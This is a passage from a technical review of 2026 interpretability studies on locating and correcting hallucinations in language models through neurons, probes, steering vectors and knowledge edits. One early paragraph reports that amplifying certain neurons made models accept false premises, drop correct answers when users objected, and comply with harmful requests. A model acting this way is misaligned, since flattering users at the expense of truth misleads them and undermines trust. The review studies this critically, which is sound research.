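| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Classifiers using the chosen neurons did 14–20 percentage points better on trivia than those using random neurons, and the advantage mostly carried over to biomedical questions and questions about invented entities. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, whose classifier did worse than guessing on invented entities. It used only about nine neurons, so it may have missed whatever distinguishes this kind of error. Classifiers using random neurons still beat guessing on trivia in every model, which suggests that traces of the error are spread widely through the network.

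Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of the H-Neurons by a factor between 0 and 3. Higher factors generally made six models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. The models also more often followed a misleading passage, abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and complied with harmful requests. The increase was steeper in the smaller models and not always steady. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, the tendency to give in to objections rose and then fell.

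Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to satisfy the user at the expense of the truth. This doesn't show where factual errors arise, because none of the four tests measures how often the model gets an ordinary question wrong. The main experiments also amplified only the chosen neurons, so they don't show what amplifying random ones would do. Gao and colleagues also say that simply suppressing or amplifying the neurons isn't enough to control hallucination effectively.

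The neurons seem to form during pretraining. Classifiers trained on the instruction-tuned models also worked on the corresponding base models, and instruction tuning changed the weights of these neurons relatively little.

### The 2026 replication

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work with Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. The classifier still detected hallucinations. Using four to nine of Gemma's 348,160 neurons, it reached AUCs of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on Natural Questions. They then ran five diagnostics to check whether these neurons were special or merely useful for prediction.

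Of 22 neurons the classifier chose across the three datasets, 19 had a correlation in activity above 0.7 with at least one neuron it had left out. An L1 penalty chooses almost arbitrarily between such similar neurons. Suppose two neurons always make identical contributions and the classifier needs a total weight of 2. The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all give the same predictions and the same penalty, so a slight difference in the data can decide which neuron the classifier keeps.

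**Stability under resampling.** Neuron selection was repeated on five random resamples of the training data. The average Jaccard similarity between the selections was 0.47 for trivia, 0.69 for biomedical questions and 0.45 for Natural Questions. All three are below the study's threshold of 0.7, although two selections of equal size with these similarities would still share about 60–80% of their neurons.

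**Agreement with a different penalty.** An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights. In the example above, it gives 4 for (2, 0) and 2 for (1, 1), so it divides the weight among similar neurons. When neurons were ranked under L2 and the same number were taken from the top, only 0–25% of the chosen neurons were among them. If a few neurons carried most of the information, they should rank near the top under either penalty.

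Switching off the chosen neurons lowered Gemma's accuracy on trivia from 0.496 to 0.472. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 0.482, so more than half of the drop may have had nothing to do with which neurons were chosen. Cavus and colleagues describe the effect as significant beyond the random baseline, but the test they report compares switching off the chosen neurons with no intervention. In the medical model, switching off the chosen neurons lowered accuracy on biomedical questions from 0.486 to 0.477, while switching off random neurons raised it to 0.504.

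Switching these neurons off lowered accuracy, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them for correction. If they caused false answers, accuracy should have risen. Switching them off may have made the model refuse more often, which would fit the compliance account. The judge counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy alone can't distinguish refusals from additional false answers.

**Overlap between datasets and models.** Gemma's sets for trivia and biomedical questions shared four neurons, far more than the 0.0002 expected by chance. Its sets for trivia and Natural Questions shared one, and no neuron appeared in all three sets. Three neurons from Gemma's trivia set also appeared in the medical model's set for biomedical questions. One of these three, neuron 4146 in layer 16, was also one of the four shared by Gemma's trivia and biomedical sets, so it is a reasonable candidate for further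 tests.

The sets for biomedical questions and Natural Questions had no neurons in common, but the classifier trained on Natural Questions detected biomedical errors with an AUC of 0.81. Different neurons can evidently carry much the same information. Lee and colleagues found something similar in residual stream activations, where 200 selected dimensions gave an AUC of 0.933 and 100 random ones gave 0.840.

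Transfer was much weaker between more varied tasks. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained similar classifiers on six domains in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their average AUC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature. But their domains include classifying the sentiment of financial news, making moral judgments and finding vulnerabilities in code. A mistake on one of these tasks may have little in common with naming the wrong year for a bridge collapse, so poor transfer doesn't rule out a shared mechanism for factual errors.

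The replication gives little support for the idea that a small set of neurons causes hallucinations, because the effects were small, and correlated neurons might have produced them just as well. Lee and colleagues point out that such a set could still exist while many other neurons merely reflect its activity. The replication also covered only two closely related models, and its thresholds are rules of thumb.

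### Controls for claims about location

A researcher who claims to have found where errors arise should be able to pass several further tests:

1. **Vary the setup.** The location should survive a change from noise to replacement and from probability to score difference. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers before trying windows, and changing which words in the prompt to corrupt.
2. **Use a matched control.** *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also patching in unrelated activations. For neurons, the control can be an equal number from the same layers, and the statistical test should compare the two interventions directly.
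3. **Disable and restore.** Disabling a component tests whether the behavior depends on it, while restoring it tests whether it is enough to bring the behavior back. The attention heads in Sun and colleagues' experiment passed the first test and largely failed the second.
4. **Repeat the search.** The same components should reappear with resampled data, reworded prompts and other datasets. A detector that works on new data is weaker evidence, since it can work with entirely different neurons.
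5. **Try the close correlates.** Cavus and colleagues propose intervening on neurons that are highly correlated with the chosen ones, but haven't yet done so. If the effect is the same, the chosen neurons aren't a unique location.
6. **Check for general damage.** A component may look responsible for an error only because disturbing it disrupts everything. The researcher should test right answers and unrelated abilities too, which the replication did not do.

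## Can a signal that reveals an error be used to remove it?

In 2026, several research groups tried to prevent false answers by using probes that predict them from a model's activations, then pushing the activations away from the direction the probe associates with error. This rarely corrected many more answers than it made wrong. Some of the experiments are too weak to show why.

### Reading a signal and writing one

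The weights w of the best linear probe need not be the best vector v to add when steering. Suppose one number in the residual stream is higher by 1, on average, when an answer is false, but also varies with the formality of the question. A second number varies with formality in the same way but does not depend on whether the answer is true. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the effect of formality. Steering along w would change both numbers, although only the first differs between true and false answers.

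More generally, let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes and Σ the covariance within each class. If the activations are normally distributed and both classes have the same covariance, the best probe is w ∝ Σ⁻¹Δμ. The obvious direction for steering is Δμ itself. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a range of directions between the two,

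w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where I is the identity matrix and a larger λ moves the direction toward Δμ. To compare them fairly, they set each vector's strength so that it changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They used three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, steering favored directions closer to Δμ than probing did.

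Reusing a trained probe's weights for steering is therefore a poor choice. That can't fully explain the failures described below, because most of the vectors in those experiments were differences between averages.

A more basic difficulty is that a probe can detect an error without supplying the correct answer. If an engineer adds the probe's direction v, scaled by α, after the last layer, the score of each token t changes by about α u(t)·v, where u(t) is the output head's vector for that token. This change is the same for every question, so if it favors "79" over "87" for the Tay Bridge, it does so for every other date too. At an earlier layer, the same vector can affect different questions differently, because later layers combine it with the rest of the residual stream, but the vector itself still contains no information about when the bridge fell.

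### No corrections in 42 configurations

In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, from GPT-2 Small with 117 million parameters to Qwen2.5-7B, on 500 TriviaQA questions each. For each model, they took the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers at the layer where their probe worked best, and added a multiple of it to the residual stream at the last position of the prompt. They tried three strengths in each direction, and none of the 42 combinations of model, strength and direction turned a wrong answer into a right one.

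Exactly zero corrections is a suspicious result. Qwen2.5-7B got about 180 questions wrong, and almost any disturbance strong enough to change its answers should have corrected a few by luck, as resampling alone did in Akarlar's experiment. Roy and colleagues also found no corrections when they sampled tokens at random. Random sampling should have corrected some answers even without steering, unless each run reused the same random seed and the steering vector changed almost nothing.

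The vector may have been too weak to affect the answers, or a coding error may have kept it from working. Roy and colleagues don't report how many answers changed or how many right answers became wrong, and they didn't check that the same code could steer a behavior known to respond to steering. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether the signal has no causal role or the settings were badly chosen. The smallest models add little evidence. GPT-2 Small answered only 13% of the questions correctly, so it probably lacked most of the facts.

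Their comparison of detectors is more informative. The table gives each model's accuracy and three AUCs. The "best probe" column uses whichever of the first five positions worked best, which slightly favors the probe.

| Model | Accuracy | Best probe | Output confidence | Probe before the first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 0.481 |
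| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 0.603 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 0.630 |

Output confidence outperformed the probe in the five largest models. The largest gap was 0.101, for Pythia-6.9B, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 0.157. These probes are much weaker than those of Obeso and colleagues, who trained on far more data.

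Roy and colleagues argue that the probe's real advantage is timing, since it can flag a question before the model has written anything. But the early signal was weak. It was significantly stronger before the first token than four tokens later in only two models, and only in Pythia-1.4B after correcting for the number of tests. Without a probe, a detector could use the entropy of the first token's probabilities just as early, since the model computes them at the same position, but Roy and colleagues measured confidence only over whole answers.

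### A better-controlled test on medical questions

Liu (2026) ran a much more thorough experiment in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*. The experiment concerns multi-step reasoning on medical exam questions, so its results may not apply to simple errors of fact.

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B answer each of 10,178 multiple-choice questions ten times, reasoning before it chose an option. If at least six of the ten answers were right, Liu labeled any wrong ones longer than 200 tokens "overthinking". More than 99% of all wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means an error on a question the model usually gets right. These errors made up 31% of the wrong answers. Missing knowledge is an unlikely cause, since the model could evidently solve these questions.

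A probe applied at the end of a response distinguished overthinking errors from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy. It distinguished them from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, but always guessing "other" would have scored 66.7%.

Liu then tried 29 steering configurations on 1,273 new questions, varying the vector, the layers and the strength. None reliably improved accuracy, and a few made it clearly worse. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for some of these configurations and two other interventions.

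| Intervention | Change in accuracy | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector chosen for the type of failure | −0.2 | 32.0% | 17.4% |
| Same, but taken from the end of the prompt | +1.6 | 34.7% | 16.4% |
| Overthinking probe's direction | +1.5 | 36.0% | 15.8% |
| Overthinking probe's direction, doubled | −3.8 | 33.7% | 22.4% |
| One shared vector for every question | −12.1 | 28.2% | 33.7% |
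| Erasing the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 31.3% | 20.7% |
| Learned non-linear edit | +2.8 | 33% | 12% |

These vectors clearly changed the model's answers. In the first row, steering fixed about 142 wrong answers and broke about 144 correct ones. In the three conditions Liu examined in detail, 38–56% of the answers changed. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation, because the unsteered model's accuracy ranged from 64.0% to 67.4% between runs.

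Liu also used the same code to steer the model toward refusing requests. On 50 borderline requests, refusals rose from 4 to 9 at the best setting. This confirms that the code could change behavior in the intended direction. It is less useful for judging the strength of the steering in the medical tests, because the refusal test used later layers and mostly larger multiples.

These results do not rule out a small benefit. The 95% confidence interval for the first row of the table runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points. Accuracy also covers all 1,273 questions, including many that the model may have lacked the knowledge to answer, so a modest gain on the overthinking errors alone could be too small to detect in the total.

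Erasure tests the signal differently. If d is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the signal, erasing it means replacing the activation vector h with

h′ = h − (d·h)d,

so that h′ has no component along d. If d carried nothing but the error, this should have helped. Instead, accuracy fell by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing d cost 3.9 points, whereas erasing random directions changed accuracy by +0.3 points on average, and the worst of ten cost 2.0. The direction therefore seems to matter to the model's reasoning, including the reasoning that leads to right answers.

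Liu had more success using the activations to decide when to abstain. A probe trained to distinguish right answers from wrong ones had an AUC of 0.716 on held-out answers to the training questions and 0.610 on the test questions. The best measure of output confidence had an AUC of 0.569 on the test questions. When the system answered only the 60% of questions with the best probe scores, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 72.3%. The filter is fairly imprecise, since those figures imply that more than half of the withheld answers were right.

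Many of the errors were nevertheless correctable. Taking the majority of ten sampled answers raised accuracy to 72.7% without leaving any question unanswered. This method requires ten times as much computation and does not use the internal signal.

### Triage, arithmetic and code

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap between detection and correction, in a test of whether models recognize medical messages that need urgent attention. Of 400 cases, 144 were hazardous, and Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of those, or 45%. A linear probe on the same model separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of 0.982. The paper describes this as a "53-percentage-point gap" between knowledge and behavior.

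That description isn't justified, because an AUC and a detection rate are different quantities. The choice of cases may also have inflated the probe's score. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 benign ones were real patient messages, so a probe that detected only the source of a case would have an AUC of about 0.83. The low detection rate is also partly an artifact, because the program that scored the replies looked for keywords and missed advice phrased in the third person, such as telling staff to contact the patient's doctor. A refined version of the program raised the detection rate to 73%, so roughly half of the 79 hazards counted as missed may have been detected.

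Basu and colleagues tried four ways of correcting the misses:

- In Steerling-8B, a model built around labeled medical concepts, suppressing hazard-related concepts fixed 17 of 85 misses and broke 25 of 47 correct detections. Suppressing random concepts fixed 26 and broke 29.
- In Qwen, setting the 20 features most associated with hazards to the levels seen in correct detections changed no classification at all. Neither did setting random features.
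- Pushing activations at layer 22 toward those of correct detections fixed 6 of 79 misses and broke 6 of 65 detections. At five times the strength, it fixed 16 and broke 5.
- A similar vector at layer 23 fixed 5 and broke 5 at low strength, no better than a random vector. At ten times that strength, it fixed 19 and broke 4.

The last two results show that a test at one low strength can miss an effect. At five times the low strength, a random vector at layer 23 fixed 3 cases and broke 9, so the gains at high strength probably don't come just from disturbing the model. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before testing a random vector at the highest strength. These counts cover only hazardous cases, so a vector that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would score perfectly. Judging the gain therefore also requires knowing the number of new false alarms among the 256 benign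 cases.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) replaced an intermediate result in two- to four-step arithmetic problems with a wrong one and asked the model to continue. Across four models, one tested both with and without extended reasoning, probes detected the error with AUCs above 0.98. But the same probes predicted whether the error would make the final answer wrong with AUCs of only 0.47–0.53, no better than guessing.

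That second result is weaker than it looks. The models got only 23–31% of the problems right without a planted error, and 4–8 percentage points fewer with one. Few answers therefore went from right to wrong, and those were the ones the probe had to predict.

Goel and colleagues also used the probe to trigger repairs. In one method, the model redid the previous step when the probe fired, and the new result replaced the old one. This cut the share of cases in which the probe fired from 96–100% to 32–39%, but on 65 problems with Qwen2.5-3B it corrected 21 wrong answers and made 16 correct ones wrong. The model often failed the problem for other reasons, so removing the planted error and its signal didn't prevent the failure. A second method sampled four versions of the next step and kept the one with the lowest probe score. It corrected 4 answers and made 1 wrong, and with Llama-3.1-8B it corrected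 4 and made none wrong. These numbers are small, but using the probe to choose among the model's own steps seems to do less damage.

Code-writing models show a similar pattern. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, steering DiffuCoder-7B in either direction lowered its pass rate. The model passed 43.3% of tests without steering, 38.8% when steered toward activations typical of passing programs, and 29.8% when steered toward those typical of failing ones. In a follow-up with 30 tasks, it solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered in the direction meant to help, and 5 when steered in the direction meant to harm.

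### Why the push might fail

The signal may only correlate with error. A probe can detect that a question is hard without detecting anything that makes the answer wrong. Akarlar used a probe to predict, before Qwen2.5-1.5B wrote anything, how often it would hallucinate on each of 61 prompts. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.776, but the correlation mostly disappeared within single categories of prompt, falling to −0.05 for prompts about invented things and −0.20 for prompts with a false premise. The probe had apparently learned to identify the category. Pushing the activations away from "a question about an invented treaty" would not give the model any true facts about the treaty.

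*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that a linear probe decoded the truth perfectly, but adding the probe's direction to the residual stream at the position where the model predicts its answer had no consistent effect on how often it answered truthfully. Using the true label to choose the sign of the added vector didn't help. The added vectors were at most 8.6% of the residual stream's typical length, so these results don't rule out an effect at higher strengths.

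Liu favors another explanation, that the signal shares directions with computation the model needs. Pushing along such a direction would fix some answers and break others, as happened. The damage from erasure supports this, as does the earlier finding that switching off the H-Neurons also lowered accuracy. But Liu notes that the data are equally consistent with the direction itself being a necessary part of correct reasoning.

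Liu's geometric evidence is less convincing. About 88% of the average failure vector lies along a direction common to all types of failure. This shows that the errors share a signal, but not that the signal overlaps with useful computation. Liu contrasts the failure vector with the refusal direction, 99.9% of which lies outside the shared direction, and suggests that such separateness may predict whether steering works. But a random vector with 4,096 dimensions would be about as separate, and there is no reason to expect it to steer anything useful.

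Later layers might also undo the change. In preliminary experiments, Akarlar removed a direction that predicted hallucination with about 80% accuracy, but the signal reappeared in later layers within two to three steps, and the model still hallucinated. The paper tested only one small model and gives no further figures for this result. The signal can also return without any active repair by later layers, because once the model has written a wrong word, attention at every later position can read that word and produce the signal again.

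Independent studies have found that models compensate for some internal changes. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that after disabling one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found the same tendency after disabling individual attention heads, across model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete, varied between prompts and sometimes went too far.

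Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account of this compensation. They studied four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters that judged statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried about half of the verdict. They varied the signal λ in these neurons from its normal value, +1, through 0 to the value for the opposite verdict, −1. Within that range, the contribution of a later component r was close to a straight line:

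E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the neurons. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and for 52 of those it was negative. A component with a negative slope always pulls against the verdict neurons, so weakening them also weakens the opposition. It looks like a repair, but nothing has switched on in response to the damage.

If steering meets the same kind of opposition, later layers should reduce its effect by a roughly constant fraction, and stronger steering should still affect the output. The triage study's results at high strength would fit this. But a constant fractional reduction doesn't explain why Liu's vectors changed so many answers without improving accuracy. Ahmad and colleagues chose components linked to words for true and false, so the proportion that oppose the signal may differ among other components.

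Steering sometimes fails because the model lacks the relevant fact. Missing knowledge probably explains many of GPT-2 Small's errors, but not the errors Liu calls overthinking. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* also showed, using questions about scientists, that a model can know the relevant facts and still answer incorrectly.

The vector may also be too coarse to specify a repair. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* points out that two programs labeled "fail" may need different fixes, such as a different boundary condition for one and a different algorithm for the other. Each wrong date likewise needs its own replacement. This seems the most natural explanation for the asymmetry in the code experiment, because one vector can damage many programs in the same way, but each broken program needs a different fix. The explanation would apply even if the signal were causal and later layers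 did not change it.

### How narrow the tests were

These experiments mostly added one fixed vector, or a few, to the residual stream. ITI reported gains from steering attention heads instead, so steering doesn't always fail. But its main test, TruthfulQA, may suit a fixed vector unusually well, because making a model more cautious in general could help it avoid many popular misconceptions. General caution wouldn't supply specific facts, such as the dates of different bridges.

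Fixed vectors are also the simplest intervention. Liu trained a small network on the same labels to compute a different change for each activation. It raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 right ones wrong. The gain was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the unsteered model's accuracy varied by more than that between runs, so the result needs replication before anyone relies on it. Another option is to use the signal in training, as RLFR does.

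Even an intervention that carries a lot of information may correct few errors. Akarlar's patches contained far more than one direction, but they corrected at most a third of wrong runs. Patches from a correct run of a different prompt corrected 12.5%. There were so few trials that the true rate for patches from the same prompt could be anywhere from 18% to 53%. Most of these prompts contained a false premise or an invented name, so the rate may not apply to ordinary factual questions.

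### An experiment to separate the explanations

A decisive experiment would first sort errors by whether the model can produce the right answer, using the rewording test from Kim and colleagues. The researcher would then apply four interventions to the same errors at the same middle layer: the signal's direction, a random vector, an edit that adapts to each activation, and a patch from a reworded prompt that the model answered correctly. Each should run at several strengths, matched by their effect on unrelated text. The researcher would count the answers fixed, broken, withheld and merely changed, and track the signal through the later layers.

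The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| The signal is only a correlate | The vector changes the probe's score but fixes no more errors than a random vector, even if the researcher holds the signal down in every later layer |
| It shares directions with useful computation | The vector fixes and breaks more answers than a random one, and the adaptive edit breaks fewer |
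| Later layers restore it | The signal returns after a single edit, and holding it down in every later layer and at every new token fixes errors |
| The model lacks the fact | Errors that no rewording can fix resist every intervention |
| The vector is too coarse | The patch supplies the right answer, while the vector produces refusals or different wrong answers |

More than one explanation could be true, and different errors may have different causes, so the results should be broken down by type of error.

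Sadeghi and Becker have already done part of this. They asked each of three models 4,000 questions about facts of varying obscurity. For each question, they collected one answer by always choosing the most probable token and five more by sampling. They then separated errors where at least one of the six answers was right from errors where none was. They divided most of the second group into uncertain errors, where the samples rarely repeated the wrong answer, and confident errors, where at least four of the five samples repeated it. Finally, they steered the models toward "unknown".

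Steering the model with a vector toward "unknown" raised abstention by 18–44 percentage points on uncertain errors but by only 2–5 points on confident ones, so later layers didn't cancel the vector's effect. The vector rarely corrected an error even when the model could produce the right answer, so missing facts can't be the only obstacle. But because it pushed the model toward abstaining, there was little reason to expect it to produce the right name or date. Repeating the test with a vector aimed at correct answers, and with patches from successful rewordings, would show whether the problem is the vector's content or the model's resistance to change.

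## Is the layer where an error arises the best place to intervene?

Even a vector with the right content must be added at a particular layer. The proposal to intervene where an error arises assumes that the layer that causes the error is also the layer where a change works best. Researchers have tested this assumption most directly in knowledge editing, which alters a model's weights to change its answer to a particular factual question.

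### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. They ran causal tracing on each fact, with noise on the subject's name and windows of five neighboring MLPs. They then edited the fact at each of nine layers, using ROME, a method by Meng and colleagues that changes one weight matrix in a single MLP. The edit replaced a true answer with a false one. Its success was

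(p′ − p) / (1 − p),

where p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p′ its probability afterwards. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of the new answer.

Tracing was a poor guide to where to edit, because edits were not generally more successful at layers with larger tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most layers. In a regression covering all nine layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

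Those percentages exaggerate the contrast, because there was little variation to explain. ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variation presumably came from failures there. But tracing was also a poor guide when success varied more. Hase and colleagues tried four editing methods on five versions of the task, including suppressing a true answer and strengthening one. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same noisy input used for tracing. Even then, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

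These experiments are only indirect evidence about hallucinations, because GPT-J already answered correctly on every fact in them and the main task was to make it answer incorrectly. The task closest to correction, making a true answer more likely, gave similar results.

### Where information is carried and where a change works

Tracing tests which activations carry the information behind an answer, while editing tests where new information can override that information. These places can differ because each layer adds to the residual stream, and a large enough addition can outweigh earlier ones.

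Suppose layers 5, 6 and 7 each add 1 unit in favor of "87" over "79" as the year of the Tay Bridge disaster, and no other layer favors either. The wrong year leads by 3 units. Silencing layer 6 removes one source of the error but still leaves the wrong year ahead by 2. Adding 4 units in favor of "79" at layer 12 corrects the answer, although layer 12 did not contribute to the error. Real layers interact in more complicated ways, but Hase and colleagues similarly propose that an edit to one layer can override information that the model accumulates over 5 or 10 others.

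Causal tracing helped to show that recall depends on activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the editing method ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets others. Tracing may therefore be a better guide to which token to edit than to which layer.

The traced layer can also change with the wording of the prompt. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) describes tracing the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris with three differently worded prompts and getting layers 12, 16 and 20. These tended to fall in a similar region of the model, but an engineer who wanted to edit a single source layer would have to choose among them. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites further evidence from other models that tracing predicts editing success poorly, and proposes using gradients to choose the layer instead.

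### Two diffusion models that gave different results

In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) repeated the comparison in a different kind of model, one that starts with an answer made entirely of blanks, called masks, and fills them in over several steps. They edited facts in a window of four layers, moved the window through the model one layer at a time, and compared the success rates with the tracing effects at the same depths.

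The rank correlation between tracing and editing was 0.98 in a model called LLaDA but only 0.33 in another called Dream. Dream's tracing effects declined after the early and middle layers, but edits kept working across a much broader range of layers. Unreliable tracing probably doesn't explain Dream's low correlation, because two other localization methods agreed closely with tracing in both models.

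The result for LLaDA doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who compared tracing and editing fact by fact. Park and Jo compared averages for each group of layers, and used different sets of facts for tracing and editing. Their correlation of 0.98 means that recall and successful edits are concentrated at similar depths on average, not that tracing a particular fact shows where to edit it.

Park and Jo chose which layers to edit by measuring success directly, and layers 4–7 worked best in both models. With tracing, they would also have found roughly the right region in Dream, but would have wrongly concluded that later layers were much worse.

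Park and Jo also show that an edit at a good layer can fail because of how it was optimized. In LLaDA, edits at the chosen layers succeeded for 92% of one-token answers but only 27% of four-token answers. They had optimized each edit for a completely blank answer, but the model fills in a long answer one token at a time. When they included partly completed answers in the optimization, the success rate for four-token answers rose to 73% at the same layers.

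### Attention, MLPs and the residual stream

An engineer also has to choose which part of a layer to change. Simhi and colleagues compared four options in Llama-2-7B: the full attention output, the outputs of individual heads, the MLP output, and the residual stream. At each, they added a vector pointing from hallucinated answers toward correct ones, either for every question or only where a reliable detector predicted a hallucination.

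The closed-book questions came without a document. The prompt began with three wrong answers to other questions, which often led the model to answer wrongly. The open-book test again counted the document's answer as correct, even when it was false. Perplexity was measured on ordinary Wikipedia text, and lower is better.

| Vector added to | When | Closed-book accuracy | Perplexity | Open-book accuracy | Perplexity |
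|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 49.4% | 8.4 | 8.3% | 8.4 |
| Attention | Always | 57.0% | 8.3 | 23.0% | 9.0 |
| Attention | If flagged | 55.6% | 8.4 | 20.3% | 11.0 |
| Heads | Always | 51.4% | 8.4 | 11.2% | 8.6 |
| Heads | If flagged | 49.8% | 8.4 | 20.6% | 10.5 |
| MLP | Always | 50.1% | 8.6 | 12.4% | 9.8 |
| MLP | If flagged | 49.4% | 8.5 | 10.1% | 29.5 |
| Residual stream | Always | 13.9% | 86.1 | 0.5% | 2,465 |
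| Residual stream | If flagged | 62.2% | 8.5 | 13.9% | 59.3 |

Steering the residual stream every time ruined the model. Its perplexity of 2,465 means it typically gave the actual next token a probability of about 1 in 2,500, compared with 1 in 8 before steering. Steering the residual stream only when the detector raised a flag gave the best closed-book accuracy in the table and hardly affected perplexity, but it did considerable damage in the open-book test. Simhi and colleagues recommend steering attention instead, which improved accuracy in both tests with little harm.

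That advice comes from a single comparison on a 2023 model. The comparison apparently used the same multiplier, 5, for every component, so the interventions may not have been equally strong. The residual stream is a running sum, so its averages are likely to differ by more than those of one attention output. Multiplying both differences by 5 would then disturb the residual stream more, and a smaller multiplier might have avoided much of the damage.

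### Steering at different depths

The best layer for reading a signal can differ from the best layer for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a multimodal model, a probe worked best at layer 27, while steering had its largest effect at layer 20. Across three architectures, the best layer for steering was 48% to 74% of the way through the model, while the best layer for probing ranged from 29% to 100%.

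Liu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering*, compared depths with a method called USteer. At each layer it steers, USteer applies the logit lens to find the token c that the layer currently favors. It then calculates a confidence score,

g = (w(c)·z)² / ‖z‖²,

where z is the layer's normalized activation and w(c) is the output head's vector for that token. Finally, it moves the activation a short distance in the direction that raises g fastest. Unlike a fixed steering vector, this direction changes with every question and every token.

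USteer contains no information about which answer is true, so if a layer favors "87", USteer pushes the activation further toward that answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can reinforce a confident error. USteer helped most when the model was unsure. On Llama-3.2-1B, it raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points overall and 14.4 points on the 5% of answers with the lowest confidence.

To compare depths, they divided the layers of Qwen2.5-3B into three groups and tested each on 229 yes/no questions that require several steps of reasoning:

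| Layers steered | Accuracy | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.56% | 157 |
| Lower | 69.00% | 158 |
| Middle | 69.43% | 159 |
| Upper | 69.43% | 159 |

Liu and colleagues say that steering works at every depth and works better in the upper layers than in the lower ones, but the upper layers gave only one more right answer than the lower ones, and the middle layers matched the upper ones. Each result also comes from the best of nine steering strengths, so gains of one or two questions could easily be luck. In their main experiment, steering only the last eight intermediate layers gave 162 right answers, five more than without steering, which is more encouraging but still a small gain.

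The confidence signal is more reliable in the upper layers. That is a reason to read it there, but it is weak evidence of where the errors begin.

### TRACE

If the useful layer differs from question to question, no single layer will suit them all. Ranade therefore designed TRACE to choose a layer and a correction rule for each input. The method requires a list of candidate answers, such as 1879, 1881 and 1887.

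TRACE starts by scoring every candidate at every depth. It runs the model on the question followed by candidate i and applies the logit lens at each layer ℓ. The score is the average log probability of the candidate's tokens:

s(ℓ, i) = (1/mᵢ) Σ log p(ℓ, t),

where mᵢ is the number of tokens in the candidate and p(ℓ, t) is the probability that layer ℓ gives to token t. The result is a table that shows how support for each candidate changes through the model.

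The next step tests whether the candidates compete in one direction or several. If the layers differ only in how strongly they favor 1887 over the other two years, there is one direction. If one layer raises 1879 and another raises 1881, there are two. To measure this, TRACE takes the layers in the second half of the model, except the last, and subtracts each layer's average score. It then finds the eigenvalues λⱼ of the resulting table multiplied by its transpose, which measure how much the scores vary in each independent direction, and calculates

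d = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

The value of d is 1 when there is a single nonzero eigenvalue, and 100/82, or 1.22, when the eigenvalues are 9 and 1. TRACE treats a question as having several directions if d is above 1.0015, as it is for about 95% of the questions in TruthfulQA. With only two candidates, d is always 1.

One of three rules then determines the answer:

1. **Several directions: use the most decisive layer.** TRACE looks for a layer with a large gap between the top two candidates and low entropy over all of them. It adopts that layer's answer only if the answer differs from the final one, the final layer is unsure, and some layer in the second half separated the candidates much more clearly.
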